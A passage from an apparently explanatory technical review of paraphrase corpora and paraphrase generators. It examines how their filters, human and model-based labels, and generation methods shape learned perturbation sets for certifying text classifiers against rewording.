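
A cutoff of 0.4 discards almost nothing useful, and 0.6 looks like a good compromise for most purposes. Moving from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the strong share by 13 points but discards about 8 million strong pairs. The share of pairs with an important difference in content falls from 26% to 13%, but the share that are not equivalent at all is about 1% on both sides of 0.8.

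The stricter cutoff is probably the better starting point for a perturbation set, because the 18 million pairs it keeps are still about 120 times as many as QQP's positives. But roughly 2.5 million of those pairs would fall short of the top rating.

All these figures come from samples of only 100 pairs per band. Given sampling error alone, the total number of strong pairs could be between about 24.5 and 28.5 million, and the strong share of the top band between about 78% and 92%. The raters found only one pair in the top band that was not equivalent, but if the true rate were 3%, or 540,000 of the band's 18 million pairs, a sample of 100 would still contain one or none about a fifth of the time.

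The stricter cutoff also has a drawback that the strong share doesn't measure. Average overlap rises from 0.20 with no cutoff to 0.35 above 0.8, so the remaining pairs tend to reuse more of the original's phrases. Many of the 11 million strong pairs it discards are probably the larger rewordings.

Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, wanted larger rewordings, so they filtered ParaNMT for pairs with similar meaning but varied wording. Filtering with a newer similarity model cut the corpus from 51.4 million to 30.5 million pairs. Removing pairs that shared too many three-word sequences left 9.0 million, and removing those in which more than half the words matched left 2.0 million. They then kept only the 112,000 pairs whose shared words were at least 50% reordered, on a scale where 0% means the same order and 100% means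 the reverse order. Checks on length and language left 74,550 pairs, about one in 690 of the original corpus.

The shuffling step removed 94% of the pairs that reached it. ParaNMT seems to contain many pairs with changed words, but few of those also have thoroughly changed word order.

### The filter brings its own definition of sameness

The paraphrase score is a simple calculation. Let v(s) be the average of the vectors of all the words in sentence s. Then

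score(s, s′) = cos( v(s), v(s′) )

where the cosine is 1 if the two averages point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An average ignores order, so "Anna sued Tom" and "Tom sued Anna" score exactly 1. A single changed word also moves the average less in a long sentence than in a short one, so a swapped name or an added "not" may well survive a high cutoff.

The word vectors were trained on PPDB, the phrase database that Huang, Stanforth and colleagues used for synonyms. PPDB pairs English phrases that share a translation in another language, which is much the same idea of equivalence as ParaNMT's. The filter may therefore be poor at catching errors caused by ambiguities in translation. If "price" and "prize" share a foreign translation, for example, training on PPDB may have given them similar vectors.

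In a certificate built on filtered pairs, "same meaning" would be defined by a generator trained on sentences that supposedly translate the same Czech text and whose average word vectors are close. Replacing the similarity model would change the training pairs, and probably the perturbation set too, even if everyone still agreed on what the sentences mean.

Wieting and Gimpel compared this filter with two others, one based on the translation system's own score and one on three-word overlap. They ranked the corpus by each filter, trained embeddings on samples from each tenth, and measured how well the embeddings matched human similarity ratings. The best tenth under each filter gave 83.3 for the paraphrase score, 83.2 for the translation score and 83.1 for overlap. Differences this small are a poor reason to prefer one filter, and the test doesn't measure how many changes of meaning each filter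 lets through.

This score and a PAWS-trained filter would complement each other, since the score can reject paraphrases whose content differs from the original and the filter can reject those that swap names. Neither is likely to reliably catch a change from "he" to "she".

### Machine output and the standardising effect

In every ParaNMT pair, one sentence comes from the corpus and the other from the translation system, and the two differ in style as well as wording. Wieting and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of sentence apart in ten other collections of parallel text. Their stronger model was right 72% to 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

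The machine translations repeated words and phrases more often and used fewer rare words. Where a person had written "endangering", the machine translation had "put at risk". In a hotel review, a sentence about a comfortable room and helpful front-desk staff became one that called the staff "very nice" twice and the room "very nice" once. The repetition is probably milder in ParaNMT, which used a newer system than these early neural ones. *Automatic Classification of Human Translation and Machine Translation* (2021) describes research that found less varied vocabulary in neural translations than in human ones. Human translators also simplify, according to research cited in *Lost in Translation* (2019), so some of the variety may already be missing from the Czech text that the machine translates.

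A generator trained to turn the human sentence into its machine-translated paraphrase learns to clean up text. Wieting and Gimpel trained a standard encoder-decoder on ParaNMT and gave it a clumsy review sentence containing "i that it's a decent buy". It returned "it's a good buy, and i'm happy to own it". They suggest using this effect to correct grammar or to clean up inputs to another model.

Krishna and colleagues saw the same thing on a larger scale. They collected 15 million sentences in 11 styles, including tweets, Shakespeare and romantic poetry, and plotted a style classifier's vectors for a sample of them. The original sentences formed a separate cluster for each style. The clusters largely disappeared after a paraphraser trained on their filtered ParaNMT pairs rewrote the sentences.

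A generator that standardises its input is useful for cleaning text but imitates an adversary poorly. Someone trying to get past a classifier is likely to try slang, misspellings, rare words and odd grammar, because its training data probably contains fewer examples of them. The classifier could be certified on sets of smooth, ordinary sentences and still fail on the text that attackers write.

Reversing the pairs would help somewhat. If the machine translation is the original x and the human sentence is the altered version x̃, the generator has to learn to make plain text less plain. Similarly, for each of their styles, Krishna and colleagues paraphrased sentences in that style and trained a model to recover the originals. Such a model adds the style to a new sentence, but it can also change the content. For example, one turned a tweet asking whether people can build AI without losing control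 over it into a question in Biblical style about whether a man can build a computer without losing his power.

Standardising a sentence can also change its correct class. In *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) searched ParaNMT for pairs in which one sentence is toxic and the other neutral. They considered only pairs with paraphrase scores between 0.65 and 0.8, because lower-scoring pairs were often not exact paraphrases and higher-scoring ones were usually both toxic or both neutral. Crowd workers then checked that the content matched and that only one sentence was offensive, which left about 1,400 pairs.

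These pairs match in content, but a toxicity classifier should label their two sentences differently. Software for removing insults relies on this difference. Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021), in *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, steer a paraphraser to keep the content and drop the toxicity, and the Joint MTS-Skoltech laboratory distributes a paraphraser trained on a filtered corpus for this purpose. If a learned perturbation set includes such rewrites, a toxicity classifier can be certified for an insult only if it also flags the polite version or misses the insult. A cutoff of 0.8 would remove many of these pairs, but only incidentally, because the score measures similarity rather than toxicity.

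### Later corpora from the same Czech sentences

*ParaBank* (Hu, Rudinger and colleagues, 2019) later used CzEng to produce several paraphrases per sentence by making the translation system avoid or include particular words. With "occur" excluded, the system changed "How often do earthquakes occur?" to "How often are earthquakes happening?" Crowd workers rated from 0 to 100 how close the paraphrases were to the original sentences, and BLEU measured how much the two overlapped.

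| Source of the paraphrase | Human similarity rating | BLEU overlap with the original |
|---|---|---|
| ParaNMT | 73.4 | 27.5 |
| ParaBank, no restrictions | 79.6 | 34.1 |
| ParaBank, one fairly common word forbidden | 76.1 | 26.9 |
| ParaBank, three fairly common words forbidden | 66.7 | 14.7 |

Forbidding one word produced paraphrases that were rated higher than ParaNMT's at about the same overlap, probably because of a better translation system and cleaner data. Forbidding three made the wording much more varied but lowered the rating by almost ten points. Such restrictions can change the meaning considerably. Under them, a rewriting model that Hu and colleagues trained on ParaBank gave "Hey, there's nothing you can do about it" as one version of "Hey, it's nothing to be ashamed of".

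To build ParaBank 2, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2019) cleaned the parallel corpus before making any paraphrases (*Large-scale, Diverse, Paraphrastic Bitexts via Sampling and Clustering*). To remove misaligned pairs, they discarded a Czech-English pair if translation models gave it too low a probability. After this and a check on characters, 19.7 million of the 57.1 million pairs (35%) remained. For each remaining sentence, they sampled 150 translations, grouped similar ones, and kept up to five from different groups. They also scored how well each candidate translated back into Czech, which penalises omissions.

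The best-ranked paraphrases in ParaBank 2 received an average similarity rating of 84.4, compared with 83.2 for ParaNMT, and shared fewer words with the originals. ParaNMT scored ten points higher here than in the ParaBank evaluation, although the sentences were the same except that cleaning had removed 24 of the 400. Removing those 24 could have raised the average only to about 78, even if they had all scored zero. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the ratings themselves, so similarity scores from different studies are not directly comparable.

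The average also doesn't show how low the worst paraphrases score, which matters most for a worst-case guarantee. The lowest-rated of the five paraphrases for each sentence averaged 72.5, while the highest-rated averaged 91.2.

Huang and colleagues built ParaAMR without translating sentences into another language. They converted the English sentences used to build ParaBank 2 into Abstract Meaning Representation graphs, which show concepts and the relations between them. They then chose a new concept as the starting point of each graph and had a model turn the graph back into English. This tends to put a different part of the sentence first, so the structure changes more than in the earlier corpora. Crowd workers rated 300 pairs from each corpus.

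| Corpus | Nearly equivalent | Unimportant details differ | Important information differs | Difference in sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaNMT | 28.7% | 46.7% | 24.6% | 13.9 |
| ParaBank | 26.8% | 49.0% | 24.2% | 14.5 |
| ParaBank 2 | 26.8% | 50.3% | 22.9% | 17.4 |
| ParaAMR | 26.5% | 47.2% | 26.3% | 22.1 |

The last column comes from a separate automatic comparison and counts the edits needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's. ParaAMR's pairs vary much more in structure than ParaNMT's, but the shares of pairs with good and bad matches in meaning are nearly the same. With 300 pairs per corpus, the differences in those shares are within sampling error.

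The crowd workers' ratings for ParaNMT are higher than the experts' ratings in 2017. The experts' top rating allowed unimportant differences, so it corresponds roughly to the first two columns combined. Those columns total 75%, while the score bands imply that 56% of pairs would get the experts' top rating. The crowd workers may have been more lenient, or their sample may have been cleaner. Either way, between a quarter and nearly half of the unfiltered pairs appear to change something important, and fewer than a third are close to fully equivalent.

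Replacing Czech with a graph also changes which distinctions get lost. ParaAMR keeps the word "price", while the Czech-based corpora change it to "prize" or "award". But the graphs do not record whether a noun is singular or plural, and one of ParaAMR's paraphrases turns "this price" into "these prices".

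## Newer corpora: people and language models writing pairs to a stated standard

The older corpora mostly contain sentence pairs that were found, or generated by a program, before anyone judged whether the two sentences meant the same thing. For two newer corpora, people or a language model followed instructions to write new sentences that matched existing ones.

Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, told their writers to count two sentences as paraphrases if and only if each follows from the other, a relation called mutual implication. The idea comes from inferentialism, the philosophical view that a statement's meaning lies in what one can infer from it and what one can infer it from. Many of MRPC's loosely equivalent pairs would not meet this strict standard.

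Mutual implication suits a robustness guarantee well. If a classifier's correct answer depends only on what a sentence states, two sentences that imply each other must have the same correct answer. The rule is less reliable where tone matters, since a rude complaint and its polite version may imply each other but require different answers.

### Paying people to reword

In the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task, crowd workers received a sentence from MRPC or from a fresh collection of translated Czech text. They had to write a sentence that implied the original and followed from it but had a structure as different as possible. Software calculated the payment in dollars:

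reward = mi / (1 + e^(5 · BLEURT))²

Here mi is 1 if a neural network classifies each sentence as implying the other, and 0 otherwise. BLEURT is a learned similarity score, usually between −2.2 and 1.1. A rewording with mi = 1 earns about half a cent at a BLEURT of 0.5, 25 cents at 0 and 85 cents at −0.5. It earns nothing above 0.5, so swapping one synonym rarely earns money.

Workers could press a button to see what a sentence would earn, then revise it. The corpus contains all 5,007 sentences they checked this way, written for 1,631 originals. The network classified 3,232 (65%) as mutually implicative, and 2,659 (53%) also had a BLEURT score low enough to earn money. That gives slightly fewer positive pairs for training a generator than MRPC, but the wording within each pair differs much more.

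The 1,775 rejected attempts are also useful as negatives because they could supply examples of dropped facts, which PAWS lacks. In one, a worker shortened a sentence about a smooth evacuation and left out that nobody had told the passengers what was happening.

### A network that decides what follows

People wrote the sentences, but the network, a version of the language model RoBERTa, supplied every label. It was trained on four collections of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. It labelled "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent to "Break a leg!", though only the second wishes someone luck. It rejected a pair in which the only real change was to add "Florida" after "Fort Lauderdale". Whether the state follows from the city depends on how much geography the reader is assumed to know, which the rule doesn't specify.

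The payment scheme probably makes wrong acceptances more common. Workers earned the most when the network classified two sentences as implying each other but BLEURT, a metric tuned on human ratings, scored them as dissimilar. Some of those pairs are excellent paraphrases that BLEURT scored too low. Others are pairs that BLEURT scored correctly and the network misclassified, and a worker who happened to write one had no reason to revise it.

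Nighojkar and Licato also note that some of the sentences are questions, which are neither true nor false. Ordinary implication doesn't apply to them, but the network still outputs a result.

To test an existing paraphrase detector, they trained a smaller RoBERTa model on TwitterPPDB, a corpus of 51,524 pairs of tweets that share a link. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect labels, was 0.358 on MRPC's test pairs and 0.222 on the new corpus. Its F1 score on the new corpus was 0.746, lower than the 0.784 it would get by calling every pair a paraphrase. This is a poor result, but a model trained on QQP or PAWS instead of tweets might do better or worse.

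Adding 3,746 of the new pairs to the training data raised the coefficient on held-out pairs from 0.218 to 0.440. Adding about 138,000 more from a language model tuned with the same reward raised it to 0.525. The same network labelled both the training and test pairs, so part of the gain may come from the trained model learning that network's mistakes.

### How people apply the rule

Gold, Kovatchev and Zesch (2019), in *Annotating and analyzing the interactions between meaning relations*, measured how far mutual implication differs from what people ordinarily call a paraphrase. For each of 520 sentence pairs, ten crowd workers judged whether the two sentences had approximately the same meaning. In separate tasks, workers judged whether each sentence made the other true.

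The workers called 160 pairs paraphrases. In 64% of these, the two sentences implied each other. In 28%, the implication ran in only one direction, and in 8% there was none. In one pair without any implication, one sentence states that girls everywhere have a higher chance of a good education, and the other states that girls everywhere get one. Of all the pairs whose sentences implied each other, 94% were also paraphrases.

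People do not apply implication very strictly either. The workers decided that "School makes students anti-social" and "School usually prevents children from socializing properly" imply each other, although "usually" allows for exceptions. They said the same of a statement that the Bible is written in Latin and a statement that reading it requires studying Latin. Those are different claims, and each implies the other only if the reader adds assumptions. Workers agreed with the majority slightly less often on implication (83%) than on paraphrase (87%), even though implication sounds like the stricter question.

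### ParaFusion: two million pairs from a short prompt

Five thousand attempts are few for training a generator. Jayawardena and Yapa used GPT-3.5 to build a much larger corpus, *ParaFusion*. They took about 750,000 sentences from MRPC, QQP, the Wikipedia part of PAWS, ParaNMT and both versions of ParaBank, and removed about 50,000 that OpenAI's moderation software flagged as offensive. They then had GPT-3.5 write five paraphrases of each remaining sentence, and discarded about 10,000 sentences that were not in English. They formed about 2 million pairs from the originals and their rewrites.

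Some pairs consist of two rewrites of the same original. Even if each is close enough to the original, the two may differ more from each other, as in the short chains used to infer labels for PAWS.

The prompt includes a request for varied words and grammar but no definition of a paraphrase, and no later step rejects pairs for a change in meaning. One of the paper's examples of a good rewrite would fail mutual implication. The original describes the writer Stoyan Mihaylovski as a renowned intellectual and his works as surprising, while the rewrite omits his renown and describes the works as "remarkable".

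The method still avoids a major fault of ParaNMT, because GPT-3.5 reads the English sentence directly and does not work from a Czech word that could mean either "price" or "prize". The model can also rewrite film reviews or customer complaints as easily as news, which would fill the gaps in subject matter that limit the older corpora. However, the moderation filter removes much of the text that a toxicity classifier most needs to handle.

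Jayawardena and Yapa measured differences in grammar by counting tree edits, as in the comparison of ParaAMR with earlier corpora, and differences in wording with more than a dozen measures. One of these, the share of words not in common, rose from 19% in the old pairs to 40% in the new pairs for PAWS sentences, and from 37% to 53% for QQP. Four annotators rated about 7,000 old and new pairs for similarity of meaning, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (identical or nearly so), and GPT-4 rated the same pairs.

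| Source of the original pairs | Tree edits, original and rewritten | Meaning rated by people | Meaning rated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 18.7 → 29.1 | 4.26 → 4.53 | 4.61 → 4.99 |
| QQP | 9.3 → 16.9 | 4.25 → 4.49 | 4.35 → 4.97 |
| PAWS (Wikipedia) | 9.5 → 27.0 | 4.79 → 4.42 | 4.87 → 4.95 |
| ParaNMT | 3.1 → 9.3 | 4.51 → 4.42 | 4.49 → 4.84 |
| ParaBank | 2.1 → 9.3 | 4.66 → 4.42 | 4.66 → 4.84 |
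| ParaBank 2 | 3.8 → 9.3 | 4.11 → 4.42 | 4.07 → 4.84 |

The last three rows share one set of rewrites. The rewrites had more varied grammar in every row, but people judged that they preserved meaning less well than the pairs in PAWS, ParaNMT and the first ParaBank. GPT-4 rated the rewrites higher in every row. If Jayawardena and Yapa had relied on GPT-4 alone, they would have reported three gains where people saw losses. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 come from the same company, and GPT-4 may rate prose like its own more highly.

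Automatic similarity scores are also inconsistent. OpenAI's embedding model gave the rewrites of sentences from the translated corpora an average similarity of 95.0%, about the same as for ParaNMT's pairs. Another model, SimCSE, gave them 74.3%, compared with 87.5% for ParaNMT's pairs. The paper attributes low scores to less sophisticated models, but it lists SimCSE among the advanced ones.

None of these averages gives the share of wrong pairs. On the human scale, even a score of 4 allows "slight differences in wording or expression", which every paraphrase has.

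### The habits of the writer model

Another of ParaFusion's examples rewords a description of gravity moving water to say that the water's movement "is facilitated by the force of gravity". A generator trained on two million such pairs would probably learn to write like GPT-3.5. ParaNMT has a similar standardising effect.

A language model asked for a particular kind of rewording doesn't always produce it. In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Instructions on Paraphrase Generation*, Vahtola, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 definitions and examples of 25 kinds of rewording and had it write 25 sentence pairs for each. Four annotators judged 84.7% of the pairs to be paraphrases on average, but only 69.6% made the requested change. GPT-4 did well with synonyms and with switching between active and passive. When asked for a change of viewpoint, such as from "buy" to "sell", it tended to use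 the passive instead. Adding up to ten more examples of three difficult changes did not consistently improve the results.

Some errors also changed the meaning. In one, GPT-4 shortened a sentence about a dog chasing a squirrel and replaced the squirrel with a mouse. The 15% failure rate probably overestimates how often ordinary rewriting fails, since GPT-4 had to invent sentences for awkward changes, and newer models may well do better. The annotators agreed more on whether a pair showed the requested change (a kappa of 0.71) than on whether it was a paraphrase (0.53), so the kind of change may be easier to label than sameness of meaning.

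### Judges that depend on the wording of the question

A corpus maker can filter out bad rewrites with a second language model, but then that model's judgments of "same meaning" become the labelling criterion. Michail and colleagues prompted a small Llama 3 model with differently worded questions about the same sentence pairs and showed that its judgments shift easily with the wording.

| Wording of the question | Wrongly accepted, average of five collections without paraphrases | Wrongly rejected, 167 paraphrases from linguists' guidelines |
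|---|---|---|
| "paraphrases" | 9.3% | 9.0% |
| "semantically equivalent" | 1.2% | 34.7% |
| "expressing the same content" | 1.6% | 35.3% |

The stricter wordings let fewer changes of meaning into a perturbation set, but they also remove a third of the plainest paraphrases, so a certificate would not cover many harmless rewordings. With every wording, the model rejected the pair "The boy looked up the answer" and "The boy looked the answer up".

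This Llama 3 model dates from 2024, and there seem to be no comparable figures for the strongest models of late 2026. Larger models appear more reliable than the kind of network that labelled the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) reports that GPT-4 was right on 98% of 400 hand-labelled items, and an entailment model on 85%.

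A judge should also give the same verdict whichever sentence comes first, because mutual implication is symmetric. Contradiction is symmetric too, but *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that language models failed to treat it that way for 49 pairs of mathematical sentences, about a tenth of those tested. Running every pair in both orders and discarding those where the two verdicts differ would be a simple precaution.

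The choice of filter can change the size of the set considerably. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), the average number of paraphrases per question ranged from 4.4 to 8.4 across three levels of filtering. The paper's findings about unstable answers held at all three levels, but a certificate would cover a different set of sentences at each level.

Model judges may also be too lenient. The judge in *Brittlebench* rejected only five of 2,400 rewrites, and it agreed with human annotators 94% of the time. If it passed a similar share of the rewrites they checked, most of the 6% on which they disagreed would be rewrites that it passed and the annotators rejected.

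One safeguard is to use different models for writing and judging. For *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini judged them. All three are OpenAI models, so the extra check with an entailment model from Facebook is probably more independent.

The danger is clearest where researchers already train classifiers to ignore rewording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) does this for guard models, which score text for safety, and filters paraphrases with a small model prompted to judge whether two sentences mean the same "regardless of style". The paper lists "I cannot assist with that." and "Let's move on to another topic." as a paraphrase pair, although the first is a refusal and the second may only change the subject. The guard model scored them 0.96 and 0.72 before training, and 0.94 and 0.93 after it.

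### Rules that people can check

People still check some of the newer collections against written rules. For *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students judged each of 500 question pairs. They accepted a pair only if the rewording did not add, remove or change key entities, relations or conditions. Unlike a test based on implication, this rule works for questions, but someone has to decide which details are "key".

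*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a narrower rule, that an instruction and its rewording must set the same task. Three annotators checked 328 of its 6,554 rewordings, and 319 (97.3%) passed. At that rate, about 180 of the 6,554 would set a different task. This error rate is low for a benchmark, but a generator trained on the collection could still learn from those errors.

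Corpus makers can also control word overlap directly. *MahaParaphrase* (2025), a corpus in the Indian language Marathi, divides its pairs evenly among five bands of overlap, which should prevent the shortage of low-overlap examples found in MRPC. Four native speakers checked the pairs.

Software can sometimes prove that two versions of a mathematical statement are equivalent, but someone has to judge whether a reworded film review keeps its meaning. *FormInv* (2026) used GPT-4o to write its 760 theorem rewordings, then verified some with computer algebra and others with fixed templates. Experts read every rewording that changed a definition.

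A practical compromise is to use models to flag suspicious labels and have people decide which are wrong. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues had four language models relabel 160 PAWS pairs and combined their answers. The combined label differed from the original on 36 pairs (22.5%). Two experts who saw neither label reviewed those pairs and found that about ten of the original labels were wrong, or 6.2% of the sample. Replacing all 36 labels with the models' labels would therefore have introduced more errors than it fixed. The experts did not check the pairs where the two labels matched, so any errors there would remain in the training data.

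## What generators trained on these pairs produce

A certificate covers the sentences a generator returns, which can differ considerably from the pairs in its training corpus. The generator may rarely use some kinds of rewording from the corpus, and it can make mistakes that are in none of the pairs.

### An autoencoder for questions and captions

*A Deep Generative Framework for Paraphrase Generation* (Gupta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) presents the closest text counterpart to Wong and Kolter's image generator. It is a conditional variational autoencoder made mainly of four LSTMs, networks that read or write a sentence one word at a time. The first LSTM turns the original sentence x into a vector. The second reads that vector and the paraphrase x̃, and its output determines the mean and variance of a normal distribution over codes z. The third encodes x again for the fourth, the decoder,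 which writes the paraphrase. The decoder receives the third LSTM's vector once, at the start, and z at every word.

Gupta and colleagues' training objective is the same as Wong and Kolter's except that the prior is simpler. Wong and Kolter's prior network predicts a distribution over codes from x, whereas Gupta and colleagues use the same 1,100-dimensional standard normal distribution for every sentence. To reword a new sentence, they draw a code from this distribution and decode it, and each draw can give a different rewording. For their best Quora results, they decoded with beam search, keeping the ten most probable partial sentences at each word.

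One model was trained on QQP's positive pairs and another on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with five captions each, where captions of the same photograph were treated as paraphrases. The QQP model gave three rewordings of "Which is the best training institute in Pune for digital marketing and why?"

| Output | What changed |
|---|---|
| "Which is the best digital marketing training center in Pune?" | no longer asks for reasons |
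| "Which is the best institute for digital training in Pune?" | no longer asks for reasons or mentions marketing |
| "Which is the best digital Tech training institute in Hyderabad?" | no longer asks for reasons, and both the subject and the city differ |

The model probably learned to drop "and why" from QQP, where the human-written duplicate of this question drops it too. It may also have learned to change the city from QQP, which has positive pairs that swap one desert or franchise for another.

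Gupta and colleagues count some changes of meaning as a strength. Their model turned "What is my old Gmail account?" into "How can I get the old Gmail account password?", which they take as evidence that it has learned how accounts and passwords are related. But a classifier that flags attempts to get into accounts should probably treat the two questions differently. The model trained on captions adds unsupported details more often, because two people describing the same photograph mention different things. Given a caption about a man with luggage beside a white van, it produced "A yellow van is parked at the busy street" as one of its outputs.

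Three people rated the outputs for 100 sentences from each collection on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated the human-written paraphrases.

| | Relevance to the input | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Quora, human-written | 4.82 | 4.94 |
| Quora, generated | 3.57 | 4.08 |
| Captions, human-written | 3.38 | 4.68 |
| Captions, generated | 3.00 | 3.84 |

Gupta and colleagues describe their results as close to the human-written ones. That is fair for caption relevance, where the human pairs don't match well either, but the Quora outputs are 1.25 points less relevant than real duplicates.

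The average BLEU overlap between the outputs and the human-written duplicates rose with the number of Quora training pairs, from 13.9 with 50,000 pairs to 19.0 with 100,000 and 26.2 with 150,000. Beam search raised the last figure to 37.1. QQP has only 149,263 positive pairs, so unless the 150,000 is rounded up, some of the 4,000 test pairs may also have been in the training data.

Aggarwal, Kumari and colleagues (2018), in *ReDecode Framework for Iterative Improvement in Paraphrase Generation*, built their own version of the model and got a BLEU of 14.9 on Quora, compared with the original 37.1. Their training setup may explain the gap, since they used 87,116 pairs and kept the word vectors fixed. If they also decoded without beam search, their score is not far below what the original results would predict for that much data.

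### From codes to a perturbation set

Because the prior is the same for every sentence, the perturbation set can be defined as every sentence that beam search returns for a code with norm at most ε. The decoder has to be deterministic, because if it picked words at random, one code could produce several sentences, and checking the code once would not settle the classifier's answer. A deterministic decoder divides the ball of allowed codes into regions that each produce a single sentence, so randomized smoothing can certify the classifier over the codes as it does for photographs.

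The radius is harder to choose. Nearly all codes drawn from a standard normal distribution in 1,100 dimensions have lengths between 31 and 35, so the outputs that people rated almost certainly came from codes in that range. A certificate out to radius 3.9, like the one for photographs, would cover only codes that ordinary sampling practically never draws. Sentences generated from codes near the centre may well be safer and less varied than the rated ones, but people would have to read them to check.

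Wong and Kolter's rule would set ε to the largest distance between the encoder's mean and the origin on held-out pairs. Gupta and colleagues did not measure these distances or search the codes for held-out paraphrases, so their results don't show how much of QQP a ball of that radius would cover.

### When the decoder ignores the code

An LSTM decoder can often predict the next word from the original sentence and the words generated so far. If the decoder doesn't need the code, putting information in it doesn't improve the predictions, and the encoder can reduce the KL term to zero by returning the prior for every pair. This is usually called posterior collapse, and *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) explains why training favors it. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) formally defines it as the case where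 the encoder's distribution and the model's true distribution over codes both equal the prior for every input.

With Gupta and colleagues' architecture, a fully collapsed model would still generate a reasonable paraphrase, because the decoder receives x separately from the code. But the paraphrase would be the same for every code, so S(x) would contain only one sentence no matter how large the ball is, and that sentence might not be x.

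Certification wouldn't reveal the problem. During smoothing, every noisy code would produce the same sentence, so the vote would be unanimous and the certified radius would be as large as the number of samples allowed. Theorem 1 would also hold, and with a KL term of zero, its radius would shrink to r, the radius of the ball that holds most of the prior's probability, which would look like an excellent result. The problem would appear only in the reconstruction term R, because the decoder has to predict each paraphrase without using the code.

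*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) describes this failure in an early text autoencoder and proposes two remedies. One gives the KL term almost no weight at first and increases it during training. The other hides some of the preceding words from the decoder, so it has to rely on the code. Gupta and colleagues followed the same training procedure. Their three questions about training institutes show that the decoder did not ignore the code completely, but Gupta and colleagues do not report the size of the KL term or how many distinct outputs a typical question gets.

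The remedies don't always work. *Pushing Paraphrase Away from Original Sentence* (2021) builds a later paraphrase autoencoder with LSTMs instead of the more powerful Transformer, because the KL term could fall to zero with a Transformer.

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Text Generation via Variational Encoder-Decoder Models with Gaussian Process Priors*, measured how much collapse can reduce variety. They decoded ten codes per sentence on a task that turns informal sentences into formal ones. With an earlier Transformer-based autoencoder, only about 13% of the outputs were distinct, compared with 10% if all ten outputs for each sentence were identical. For "Your age... Dude that one is old." the model returned "you are older." all ten times.

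Models built on T5, a pretrained language model, gave 79% to 91% distinct outputs on the same task. To get this variety, Du and colleagues had to multiply the variance of the codes by four, which doubles their typical distance from the mean, and by seven for paraphrasing. Many of the extra sentences were bad. Outputs for the sentence about age included "Your count count count count count" and "You're a fool, that one is old."

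*On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) found much the same trade-off when training with different targets for the KL term, with sentences that were repetitive but mostly plausible at low values and varied but incoherent at high ones. A larger ball or a larger KL term may therefore add sentences to S(x) without adding many paraphrases. A count of distinct outputs is therefore useful only if people also read a sample of them.

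### Copying the input scores well

Mao and Lee (2019), in *Polly Want a Cracker*, compared published paraphrase generators with a program that returns its input unchanged. They used BLEU, METEOR and TER. METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and for different forms of a word. TER is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the human-written paraphrase, relative to the length of that paraphrase. Lower scores are better for TER, and higher scores are better for BLEU and METEOR.

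| Data | Measure | Best published generator | Copying the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | BLEU | 43.5 | 41.6 |
| Quora | METEOR | 33.6 | 38.6 |
| Quora | TER | 39.5 | 45.2 |
| Twitter | BLEU | 45.7 | 65.3 |
| Twitter | METEOR | 20.2 | 41.7 |
| Captions | BLEU | 44.0 | 19.0 |
| Captions | METEOR | 34.7 | 23.9 |
| Captions | TER | 37.1 | 70.4 |

The Quora figures for METEOR and TER come from Gupta and colleagues, whose best BLEU was 38.3. Copying the input therefore beats their model on two of the three measures. The test questions differed, but this hardly matters because copying scored at least 39.98 BLEU on each of 1,200 random Quora test sets.

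These measures compare the output with a human-written reference paraphrase and don't account for how close it is to the input. The two sentences in a Quora or Twitter pair share many words, so an output that keeps the input's words also matches many of the reference's. Replacing a word with a good synonym lowers BLEU unless the reference happens to contain the same synonym, and 64% of the Quora questions have only one reference. Mao and Lee deleted the first 42% of each tweet, and what remained still beat the best published BLEU score.

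Gupta and colleagues' results show the same effect. They generated several outputs for each question, and picking the one that shared the most with the input raised BLEU without beam search from 26.2 to 31.4. Keeping only the 10% of outputs closest to the input raised it to about 55. Tuning a generator for BLEU in this way would shrink its perturbation set towards x alone.

Copying the input scores poorly on captions because the captions in a pair share less wording. A high score there is no better evidence of good paraphrasing, since a model can earn it by guessing what else people might mention about a picture. Aggarwal and colleagues report a BLEU of 87.7 on captions for one of their models. Two people seldom describe a photograph in nearly identical words, so I suspect that the model had access to the reference captions during testing.

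*Unsupervised Paraphrasing without Translation* (Roy and Grangier, 2019) removed the advantage of copying by adjusting each generator until its outputs overlapped with the inputs as much as human paraphrases do, at 20.9 BLEU. Overlap with the references was then below 9 BLEU for every system. This comparison is fairer, but it still scores one output at a time. Showing that a set is rich would require counting the different acceptable sentences it contains and checking whether it includes paraphrases that were not in the generator's training data.

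### Choosing the sentence structure

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) varied paraphrases by specifying their grammatical structure instead of relying on a random code. Their network, SCPN, receives a sentence and a parse template, which gives the top two levels of the grammatical tree the output should have. The template for "She drove home." specifies a statement made of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.

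SCPN was trained on parsed sentence pairs from ParaNMT. It learned to produce the second sentence of each pair from the first sentence and the second one's parse tree, and every pair was also used in reverse. At first, SCPN wrote short, formulaic sentences when it had only a template to follow, so a separate network was trained to expand a template into a full tree. SCPN then writes a sentence to fit that tree.

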